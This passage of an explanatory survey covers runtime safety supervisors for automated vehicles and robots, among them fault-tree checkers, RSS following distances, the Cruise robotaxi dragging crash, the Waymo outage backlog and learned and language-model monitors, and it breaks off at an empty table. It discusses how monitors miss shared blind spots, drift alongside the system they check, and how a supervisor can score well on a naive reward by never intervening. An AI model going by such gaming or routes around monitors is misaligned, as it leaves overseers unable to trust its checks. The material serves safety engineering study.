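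Conejo and colleagues, from Barcelona and Renault, tested their supervisor on a real car instead. They started from fault trees, diagrams that safety engineers already draw to show which combinations of failures lead to a hazard. A program converts each fault tree into a behaviour tree that repeatedly checks for those failures as the car drives. If any one of several failures can cause the hazard, the behaviour tree checks them in turn until it finds one. If the hazard requires all of them, it stops checking once it finds one absent. The supervisor then responds to each hazard as the safety analysis specifies, for example with emergency braking.

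On the Mégane, the team introduced single faults in 47 tests and multiple faults in 33. The supervisor identified the right event in 94 per cent of fault cases on average and reported a fault in 2 per cent of normal cases. In most of its errors, it named the wrong fault. It classified only one of the seven kinds of event as normal driving, in 6 per cent of cases. Average detection times ranged from about 0.10 to 0.15 seconds. In one test, the researchers forced a constant steering command, and the supervisor stopped the car a little over a second after it strayed too far from its path.

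The engineers had to tune the supervisor to keep the rate of false alarms low. At first, it reported speeding whenever the car approached a sharp bend, because the planned speed dropped immediately and the car needed time to slow down. The engineers had to decide how long the car could exceed the planned speed before the supervisor reported a fault, and a longer allowance also delays the response to real faults. The supervisor can detect only one failure at a time, since its search ends at the first one it finds. Running the checks in order of severity helps, but the right response to one fault may be wrong when there are two. For example, emergency braking after a steering fault won't work if the brakes have also failed.

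### Should monitoring be a separate layer?

Nolte and colleagues called the KTH framework well argued but objected that it seemed able only to switch between normal and degraded operation. They saw no way for the nominal channel to use the supervisor's information in its decisions. A car that has lost some braking power could leave a longer gap to the car ahead and finish its trip, but a supervisor that can only switch must either leave the driving unchanged or take over. More generally, they complained that engineers often add monitoring as an extra layer when it should be an integral part of the system.

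KTH's engineers do not appear to have published a direct reply, but the 2018 paper contains part of one. Its nominal channel receives reports on the state of the platform and can adapt to some problems by itself, for example by driving more cautiously for a while when sunlight blinds a camera. But the design has no path for sending the supervisor's own findings to the nominal channel, such as evidence from the supervisor's sensors that the nominal channel keeps detecting cars late.

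A separate supervisor is useful when a fault affects the planner's decisions, because it doesn't rely on the planner to respond correctly to a warning. A planner with a bug can misuse an accurate warning as easily as an accurate map. If every function monitors itself, engineers must also assure every function to the level that its monitoring requires, which removes much of the benefit of decomposition.

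Both arguments can be right because they concern different failures. Adapting the plan suits a gradual loss of ability that leaves the planner sound, whereas a takeover suits a sudden failure or an unsound planner. Nolte and colleagues wanted both options. Törngren's later work also includes adaptation. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, describes using awareness of the situation to adjust the driving system's decisions as it drives. The remaining disagreement is about how much engineers may rely on the adaptive part when they argue that the system is safe.

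### Dynamic risk management

Engineers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, trust that part very little but still want to use it. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) propose a supervisory loop that adjusts the safety parameters of the driving software. Designers usually set these parameters for the worst case because they can't know what conditions a particular car will meet. The car can measure some of those conditions, so it doesn't always need worst-case settings.

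The loop makes two assessments. Capability assessment determines what the system can currently guarantee. One method uses conditional safety certificates, in which experts approve guarantees beforehand and state what each one requires. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's makers don't know which tractor a farmer will use, so the machines exchange their guarantees when they connect. If the tractor's guarantees are weaker, the baler might set a lower top speed.

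Risk assessment estimates how dangerous the present situation is. The system may be able to tolerate a failed side sensor on an empty road but not in dense traffic. One Fraunhofer method uses Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of related events, to account for factors such as weather, road layout and how road users interact. A control step then uses both assessments to change the driving parameters.

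Following distance provides a good example. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for safe driving that Mobileye published in 2017, gives the minimum gap to the car in front as

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*t* + *at*²/2 + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *at*)²/2*b*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/2*b*<sub>f</sub>.

Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the rear car's response time and *a* is its maximum acceleration before it responds. The rear car then brakes at *b*<sub>r</sub> or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *b*<sub>f</sub>. The first three terms add up to the rear car's longest stopping distance, as in the Simplex braking example. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

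Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres.

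If the rear car identifies the vehicle in front as a loaded lorry that can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, the lorry's stopping distance rises to 33.3 metres and the required gap falls to 32.0. The shorter gap matters because human drivers often break the RSS rules. Schneider and colleagues warn that a car that always keeps fixed RSS distances may drive too cautiously, perhaps without becoming any safer. In dense traffic, a 40-metre gap encourages other drivers to cut in, and the car then has to brake to restore it.

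But the formula includes no safety margin. If the lorry can brake at 8 metres per second squared after all, the rear car's gap is 8.3 metres too short, and in the worst case it hits the lorry at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h). Errors in the other direction do less harm. If the car wrongly believes that its own brakes have weakened from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, it leaves 58.8 metres, which is more than it needs. Engineers could therefore let a less trusted program lengthen the gap within reasonable limits, but require much better evidence before letting it shorten the gap.

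In 2020, Fu, Groote and colleagues pointed out a further limit of RSS. It assumes that the driving system never malfunctions and that its perception detects every road user. Keeping the correct distance from the wrong vehicle does not protect the car. Adjusting the parameters for uncertain perception could help when the system detects that its perception is poor, but not when it assigns high confidence to an error.

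Schneider and colleagues accept that parts of their loop, especially risk prediction with trained models, may never reach a high integrity level. They therefore keep a conventional last layer of defence, which is responsible for safety and should rarely have to act. Their paper presents a vision for which only some components exist, and it doesn't specify this layer for the following-distance case.

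To keep the benefit of knowing about the lorry, the last layer would have to allow gaps shorter than the full 40.4 metres and brake harder when needed. With emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared, the same formula gives a minimum gap of 12.8 metres, so a car following at 32 metres would have plenty of room even if the information about the lorry were wrong. If worn brakes could achieve only 5 metres per second squared, the minimum would rise to about 29 metres, leaving only about 3 metres to spare.

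## Cruise, October 2023: the wrong response after a crash

The KTH designers left open which part of a car should be responsible when the car misjudges a situation but nothing is broken. A misjudgement of this kind made a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 much worse. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then triggered a pull-over manoeuvre, and the car drove on with her underneath.

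Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the two reports together, after redacting much of Exponent's. Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed to the crash. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, cautioned that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants.

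### The crash

The robotaxi had no passengers and was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman walked onto the crossing on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Exponent timed the events from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
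| −7.9 s | The woman steps onto the crossing |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 m) ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi, at 19.1 mph (31 km/h), begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
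| 5.8 s | A monitor detects a problem with the wheels and orders a stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

During the second movement, the robotaxi reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

The robotaxi had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would cross its own, so it did not account for the possible effects of a collision in the next lane.

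Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only by commanding the brakes as soon as she landed, and judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) was more critical. While she was crossing its lane, the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. After she landed in front of it, it took another half second to brake. There is less disagreement about the car's second movement. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

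### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's Collision Detection Subsystem was a supervisor that determined what the car did after the impact. It could change the car's goal, which is the deepest kind of intervention. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the subsystem detected a collision, then classified it by what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car would then pull over or stay where it was, depending on the classification.

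The subsystem treated the collision as one with a person, which was the safe assumption. After the Nissan struck the woman, the software tracked her only intermittently, and just before the impact it detected only an unidentified object ahead. But its rules classified anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user.

The subsystem misidentified the location of the impact. It inferred the location from where the car had been tracking objects immediately beforehand. By then, the lidars that supplied this information could detect little of the woman except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The subsystem therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. If it had classified the collision as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop. For a side impact, the rules prescribed a less drastic stop in the outermost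 lane.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have carried out even this response without moving. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the car's current position as a place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It would have stayed still if either the map or the classification had been right.

The tracker that lost the woman before the impact also supplied the evidence for classifying the impact. This was a common-cause failure, because one weakness in tracking caused errors in both the driving software and the supervisor that had to respond to the crash.

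### The evidence against a side impact

Other signals in the car contradicted the classification. A quarter of a second before the impact, the driving software had braked because it detected something directly ahead. The anti-lock brakes activated when the left front wheel ran over the woman, 1.6 seconds before the car moved off again. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera from the impact until the final stop. According to Exponent, the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. About two seconds into the pull-over, traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion.

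Each signal can have a harmless cause, such as gravel that activates the anti-lock brakes or oil that makes a wheel spin. Such causes are much less likely when the car has just hit a person and lost track of her. A supervisor could use that context by treating its classification of the crash as provisional for a few seconds and checking whether later signals fit it. Cruise's subsystem classified the crash as a side impact, and none of the later evidence changed its choice of response.

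A different supervisor, which monitored hardware and software for malfunctions, eventually stopped the car. It detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and classified this as a vehicle fault, when the cause was a trapped person. A monitor on the X-15 made a similar mistake when it classified a real spin as a gyroscope failure and switched off the yaw damping. In San Francisco the mistake was fortunate, because the robotaxi could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) to find a place to stop.

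### Which stop is safest?

The malfunction monitor ranked the car's condition in five degraded states, each with its own response.

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over at a safe place beside the road |
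| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop, steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The less able the car is to drive, the sooner it stops. This makes sense for a damaged car, which may not be able to reach the roadside safely. But the robotaxi could still drive after hitting the woman, and the danger in moving came from where she was. A ranking based on the car's condition cannot account for that danger, so the decision to move depended on the collision rules. Koopman identified the state that ended the dragging as one that slows the car gradually, which would explain why the final stop took another three seconds.

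Pulling over is often the right response to a crash. If a robotaxi scrapes a van and nobody is hurt, clearing the lane reduces the risk of a second collision and lets ambulances through. But if a person is under the car, the same manoeuvre can kill them. Engineers can check every response in a table and still cause this harm, because each one is safe only for the class of event they had in mind. As Koopman pointed out, even a "minimal risk condition" doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible, because the term refers to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

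A simple calculation shows how certain a supervisor should be before it moves the car. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under or against the car, *h* the extra harm from moving if someone is there, and *b* the harm from blocking the lane if nobody is. Moving is the better choice only if

*ph* < (1 − *p*)*b*,

which is the same as

*p* < *b*/(*b* + *h*).

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a city street for a few minutes, the car should move only when the probability that someone is under it is below about 1 in 1,000. On a foggy motorway, a stationary car could cause a pile-up, so *b* is much larger. If *h* is only 20 times *b*, the limit rises to nearly 5 per cent. These ratios are invented, but they show why neither "always pull over" nor "always stay put" is a good rule. A classifier that outputs only the most likely class doesn't give the supervisor the probability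 it needs to apply this limit. "Side impact" might be the best single guess even when there is a 30 per cent chance that someone is under the car.

Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggested that waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian would have prevented the dragging. Cruise's car contacted the remote assistance centre in Arizona, and staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman thought Cruise might have chosen an immediate pull-over because of public complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic. The only reason given in the investigation was the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition.

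### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. It said a car might pull over when it should stay still after hitting a pedestrian lying low in its path. Cruise updated the Collision Detection Subsystem to fix this and reported that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. It had already installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to the road.

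The filing doesn't explain whether the update locates impacts more accurately or makes the car stay still in more cases. The first would fix this error, but the second would also protect against misclassifications nobody has anticipated. The recall covered only the response after a crash. NHTSA separately investigated whether Cruise's cars took appropriate care around pedestrians.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the subsystem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing could easily miss a problem that rare. But if 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, there would be one such collision every 15 weeks to three years at that rate.

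Cruise did not point out the dragging when it first briefed regulators, and California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

### A power cut and a fleet of cautious cars

Asking a person for confirmation also causes problems when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major junctions. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis were still carrying passengers.

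Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of the San Francisco power outage. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

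Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the waiting times, but invented figures can show how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, the staff keep up and a car seldom waits long. If 30 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. The rule is still cautious for any one car, but it works only while the cars need help at different times, and a power cut makes them all need it at once.

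Stanford CIS noted that some stationary robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car as independent. Waymo eventually acted on the whole fleet. It paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo then began updating its whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also planned to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. In the invented example, cutting requests from 30 to 15 a minute would prevent the backlog. However, humans would then make fewer checks during a power cut, when police may be directing traffic by hand. In that case the car should not treat the junction as a four-way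 stop, and it has to recognise the officer without help.

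## Supervisors that are themselves learned: research designs and their tests

Cruise's engineers had written a response for each class of collision, and their car dragged a woman because the software misclassified the collision. A learned supervisor might respond correctly to a case that nobody listed, because a trained model can react to a scene's resemblance to others. But *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey of run-time safety checks, points out that engineers can't verify beforehand that a learning system is safe, because they don't know how it will behave. They would have the same problem with a learned supervisor.

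### Learning which controller to use

A lane-keeping network trained on sunny streets may drift in heavy rain, where another network drives well. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, built a supervisor that learns which of several networks to use in which conditions. It receives a short description of the context, *ξ*, which includes the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at a junction and how far away the next car is. For each controller *c*, it estimates the probability that the car will break a safety rule:

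*p<sub>c</sub>* = *σ*(*θ<sub>c</sub>* · *ξ*).

Here *θ<sub>c</sub>* is a list of learned weights, one for each feature of the context, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a sum of −2 gives 12 per cent. The supervisor selects the controller with the lowest probability. If even that probability is above a set limit, a fail-safe controller takes over, as in Simplex.

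Training takes place in simulation. In each round, the program picks the combination of context and controller whose outcome is most uncertain, runs it, and records only whether the car broke the rule. It refits the weights every 25 rounds. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees the result of only the option it tries.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the trained supervisor can be than the best possible supervisor of the same form. After *T* rounds, the gap in failure probability is at most proportional to log(*T*)/√*T*, so going from 1,000 rounds to 10,000 reduces the limit by a factor of 2.4. The proof assumes that the logistic formula describes the failures correctly. It also does not establish how good the best possible supervisor is, since even that supervisor will fail in fog if every network it can choose from does.

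The tests used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In one task the car had to stay in its lane, and in a harder one it also had to avoid pedestrians and other vehicles. The researchers trained 15 networks, each on a narrow set of conditions, and ran 500 simulations per method. When a weighted average of the networks' outputs controlled the car, it broke the rule in over half the lane-task runs and almost 90 per cent of the harder-task runs. Selecting one network at a time raised the success rate by around 30 per cent. The fail-safe controller raised it further, to at most 80 per cent in the lane task and 70 per cent in the harder one, at a false-intervention rate of 30 per cent.

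Those figures would be very poor for a real car, but the researchers deliberately trained each network on a narrow range of conditions. In conditions that none of the networks had been trained for, every method without access to the fail-safe failed in more than half the runs. When the researchers trained all the networks on the full range of conditions, a plain average did slightly better in the lane task than the supervisor without its fail-safe. Selection therefore helps mainly when the controllers have different strengths and at least one can handle the conditions.

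The way a supervisor's training data is gathered also affects how often it intervenes. To compare with their original supervisor, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues trained a neural-network supervisor on randomly chosen runs. In the harder task, it exceeded the original's success rate only at a setting where its false-intervention rate was about 47 per cent, while the original's was still zero. Judging by success rate alone would favour the randomly trained supervisor, even though it had nearly stopped using the networks.

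The method is fast, taking about 4.5 microseconds per selection. But the supervisor can only distinguish conditions that its inputs describe. It often confused the network for heavy rain at noon with the one for heavy rain at sunset, though this did little harm because the two drove about equally well. The context also appears to have come directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to measure the distance to the next vehicle with sensors that rain affects.

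### Retuning a controller and deciding when to plan

A learned supervisor can also keep the same controller and change its settings. Many vehicles use model-predictive control, in which the controller calculates the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds, carries out the first one and then recalculates. What counts as best depends on weights that someone has to choose. As a simple example, a controller might pick the speed *v* that minimises

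(*v* − 20)² + *wv*².

The first term penalises driving slower than 20 metres per second, and the second penalises speed itself. The minimum is at *v* = 20/(1 + *w*), so a weight of 0.25 gives 16 metres per second and a weight of 1 gives 10. A learned tuner could raise *w* near a school and lower it on an empty road.

Suppose engineers also impose a hard limit of 12 metres per second, calculated from the stopping distance. A bad choice of *w* can then make the car annoyingly slow, but it can't make the car exceed that limit. This protection disappears if the tuner can also change the limit, or if the designers treat it as one more weighted cost.

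Using reinforcement learning for this job is still largely a proposal. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, selected 641 papers on automated driving and included self-tuning in their roadmap, but listed "RL-based Meta-Control" among the directions for future research. They also noted that engineers who deploy learned planners mostly confine them to higher-level decisions and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard. *Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (2026) describes a different kind of tuner. When an event such as a sudden cut-in occurs, a compact model that processes images and text picks a strategy, which the system translates into a new objective for the model-predictive controller. The design is meant to avoid needless emergency stops and detours in unfamiliar situations.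 It was tested in the CARLA simulator.

The evidence is more detailed for a supervisor that chooses between acting immediately and stopping to plan. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) gave a simulated agent a reflex policy and a planner. The reflex policy produces an action immediately but works well only in familiar situations, while the planner works everywhere but takes time. Each action took one unit of time, and working out each step of a plan took another half unit. Planning and carrying out ten steps therefore took 15 units, compared with 10 for ten reflex actions.

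The supervisor was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the goal quickly. Its main input was an uncertainty score computed from the reflex policy, which consisted of four networks trained to imitate the planner. The score was high when the networks' outputs differed or did not clearly favor one action. The supervisor also received the distance to the goal, its previous choice and a short history of all these values.

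| Task | Time cost with learned supervisor | Time cost of best fixed strategy | Share of reflex choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Solving a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Steering around obstacles | 39.6 | 41.2 | 20% |

The learned supervisor beat all the fixed strategies, which either always used reflexes or always made plans of one set length, though in two tasks it did so by less than 10 per cent. Without the uncertainty score, its cost in the box task tripled to 73.9, and without the history it rose to 110.7. A wrong push there can be impossible to undo, so it is very important that the supervisor detects when the reflex policy can't handle the situation.

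When Labiosa and Hanna made planning take longer, the supervisor relied more on reflexes, even where the reflex policy acted poorly. The time saved sometimes outweighed the benefit of better actions. Relying on reflexes was right in those cases because the reward counts only time, but it would be wrong for a car that can hit someone. The planner also had a perfect model of the world, nothing else moved while it was planning, and the supervisor could not interrupt a plan once it had started.

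### Language models as safety monitors

A monitor that checks only a drone's position estimate and path will not stop it from landing on a burning roof if the estimate is accurate and the path is clear. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, used language models to catch this kind of hazard, on the theory that a model trained on much of the internet has learned that landing on a burning roof is dangerous. Because such models are slow, their design, AESOP, splits the work between a fast detector and a slow reasoner.

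The fast detector converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar descriptions get similar lists. It compares the new embedding *e* with stored embeddings *e<sub>i</sub>* from uneventful trips. The simplest anomaly score is

*s* = −max<sub>*i*</sub> cos(*e*, *e<sub>i</sub>*),

where the cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. The score is high when nothing in the store resembles the current scene. In the experiments, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that 95 per cent of normal scenes fell below it, which means that about one normal scene in twenty sets off the alarm by design.

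When an alarm is raised, the system consults a large language model rather than stopping the drone. It sends the model the scene description and a list of permitted responses, such as landing in a field or a car park, and the model either picks one or dismisses the alarm.

While it waits for the language model's answer, the drone must keep its recovery areas within reach. A model-predictive controller plans a path to each area and makes all the paths identical for as long as the language model may take to answer. If that is 1.5 seconds, the paths to the field and the car park separate only after 1.5 seconds, so the drone can still reach either one when the answer arrives. In practice the drone slows down and descends a little while it waits. Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone stays within its limits and reaches the selected area on time if the model of its motion is accurate and the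 answer comes before the deadline.

With AESOP, the drone reached the area that the language model selected in all 500 simulated scenarios. It did so in 23 per cent of cases with a planner that ignored the delay, and in 15 per cent with one that started planning recoveries only after the alarm. These figures measure only whether the drone could carry out the choice. The researchers tested the language models' judgement separately, with written descriptions of unusual scenes that an air taxi might meet.

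| Language model | Dangerous scenes recognised | Harmless scenes judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |

Llama 2 did little better than chance. GPT-4 did best when it reasoned step by step, but this took 19 seconds on average in the hardware tests. The simulation had allowed 1.5 seconds, a figure from earlier research. The simulated drone, at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, would fly about 47 metres in 19 seconds. For the real quadrotor, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took about 3 seconds. The quadrotor diverted when another drone was on its landing pad, and it continued when a keyboard on the ground had caused the alarm. These models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current model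 would perform. A faster model would still need a deadline, because the proof depends on one.

Sinha and colleagues left open what the machine should do if the answer never comes. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) addresses this for ships. After an external alarm, a vision-language model receives a camera image with numbered manoeuvres drawn on it and returns a number. If it times out or returns something unreadable, the ship holds its position and notifies its operators. Holding position suits open water better than a motorway. FORTRESS, reviewed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), uses such models to generate new fallback plans while the robot is moving, rather than choosing from a fixed menu. This could help in situations nobody prepared for, but engineers can check less in advance.

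Later research is cautious about connecting these models to a planner. *Vision and Language* (2026) found clear safety benefits when people wrote constraints for the planner in ordinary language. But it also tested feeding a model's general summary of the scene into a planner, and concluded from that trial that planners need explicit information about where road users are and how they are moving. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) studies a more modest role, in which a general-purpose model only warns of trouble early.

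### Rare dangers and shared blind spots

Even an accurate supervisor makes many false interventions when danger is rare. Suppose a driving program makes a million decisions, of which 100 are unsafe. Its supervisor misses 1 per cent of the unsafe decisions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the safe ones. It therefore stops 99 unsafe decisions but also makes about 1,000 false interventions, about ten for each correct one.

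In general, if a share *u* of decisions is unsafe, the supervisor catches a share *h* of those and flags a share *f* of the safe ones, then the proportion of interventions that are correct is

*uh* / (*uh* + (1 − *u*)*f*).

In the example, this figure is 9 per cent. It falls to 1 per cent if the driving program improves until only 10 decisions in a million are unsafe, even though the supervisor is as good as before.

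Measured error rates can be much higher than those in the example. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a network to judge whether a car's planned path is safe when the car may have overlooked another vehicle. They made the training examples by deleting vehicles from recordings of real traffic and scoring the plans with a slower, rule-based program. The network runs 42 times a second, misses 8.5 per cent of unsafe plans and raises false alarms on 8.1 per cent of safe ones. In a million decisions, it would let 8 or 9 unsafe plans through and produce 81,000 false alarms, or more than three per second of driving. The rate could be lower on ordinary roads, because the test scenes contained artificial perception problems. Errors would also come in bursts, because successive checks cover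 almost the same scene, but a car that braked at every alarm would still be undriveable.

The best reply is to make the first response to an alarm one that does little harm if the alarm is false. In AESOP, an alarm only starts a slower check. As an illustration, using rates from different tests, suppose the fast stage caught 95 per cent of dangers with 5 per cent false alarms, and the slow stage, like GPT-4, caught 89 per cent with 10 per cent false alarms. A million decisions would then bring about 50,000 false alarms but only about 5,000 false interventions. However, 15 unsafe decisions would get through, compared with 5 if the fast stage acted alone. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, gives an example from mathematical problem-solving in which fewer than half of an error detector's warnings were correct. The complete system still reached 88 per cent accuracy, because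 a warning only passed the problem to a more powerful language model.

Missed dangers are harder to deal with, because the driving program and its supervisor may miss the same ones. Suppose 29 of the 100 unsafe decisions come from blind spots they share, such as pedestrians in an unusual posture. The supervisor misses all 29 and 1 per cent of the other 71, so its overall miss rate is about 30 per cent. Engineers might not discover this if they test the supervisor on randomly generated errors, where its miss rate could be only 1 per cent. To find the higher rate, they would have to test it on the driving program's own mistakes.

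The risk is real because many error detectors learn from the same training data as the model they check. Shakarian describes one common method that trains the detector on the main model's training data, and another that trains alternative models on that data and treats their disagreement as a warning. The uncertainty score in *When to Plan* also relies on disagreement, in this case among four networks. If all four learned the same mistake, they would agree and the score would be low.

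Using a separately trained model seems to help. Sinha and colleagues compared several detectors in a CARLA test with deceptive objects, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Two that worked from the car's own object detector caught 40 per cent of the anomalies. One based on CLIP, a separately trained model that links images and text, caught 86 per cent with 5 per cent false alarms. The methods differed in other ways, so the gap is not due only to separate training. CLIP also used the same camera images as the car, so separate training would not help if mud covered the lens.

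### Outside the training data

CLIP's false-alarm rate was 5 per cent when its store of normal scenes included the test routes without the deceptive objects. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from the store, the rate rose to 57 per cent, because the detector reacted to unfamiliar buildings and scenery as well as to unfamiliar dangers. A car with such a supervisor would be of little use in a new town.

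This error is at least on the cautious side. A supervisor could also confidently miss a danger, and then nobody would notice until something went wrong. One way to make the supervisor less sensitive to how the scene looks is to describe it in words first, since a list of objects leaves out the colour of the buildings. Sinha and colleagues report that differences in visual appearance did not affect this version. With the Mistral language model, it caught 95 per cent of the anomalies with 5 per cent false alarms. However, the simulator supplied a correct list of objects for that test, and a real object detector can miss the dangerous object.

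Another reply is to train a monitor specifically to recognise the limits. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes one that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain. This gives the vehicle time to hand over or stop. But the monitor is also learned from examples and can meet conditions they didn't cover, so it makes sense to combine it with fixed checks that don't depend on resemblance to past scenes, such as checks on sensor range, visibility and location.

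### When both layers learn

A supervisor learns what the driving program is good at, and that knowledge goes out of date when the program changes. Labiosa and Hanna tested the favourable case, where the program improves, by training the reflex policy on the planner's actions while the supervisor was still learning when to use each. As the four networks improved, their uncertainty fell and the supervisor called the planner less, until it used only reflexes. This worked well in all three tasks. They left open whether the supervisor would detect a reflex policy getting worse, for example because new training had made it forget old situations.

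The unfavourable case could be hard to detect from inside the system. If the networks drift towards the same mistake, they disagree less, so the supervisor calls the planner less often and the planner supplies fewer examples that could correct the mistake. Each layer's behaviour then suggests that the other is working well. The simplest defence is to change one layer at a time and test the new pair on a fixed set of cases before changing the other. Engineers also need a measure of performance that neither layer influences, such as the distance to obstacles recorded by a separate sensor.

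Researchers have proposed supervisors for aircraft that keep learning in flight, often calling the approach "metacognition", psychologists' term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. *Assured Learning for Intelligent Dynamic Systems*, by Jado Puente, Budihartono and Cabrera Gaspar, describes a supervisor that calculates how closely a component's current learning matches a "healthy regime" and adjusts its parameters or learning strategy if the match is poor. The evidence is thin, since the work is a graduate project with a "reduced case study" of one controller and its abstract gives no figures. Somebody also has to define healthy learning, a problem much like choosing the MH-96's acceptable level of oscillation for the X-15. In his wider survey, Shakarian found advances in detecting errors but very little work on how a system should then use its own resources.

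### What the reward favours

When danger is rare, a supervisor can get an excellent score by never intervening. The table compares three supervisors on the same million decisions. The last column gives each supervisor's total penalty, with 1 point for each false intervention and 1,000 for each missed danger.

| Supervisor | Dangers missed | False interventions | Correct decisions | Total penalty |
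|---|---|---|---|---|
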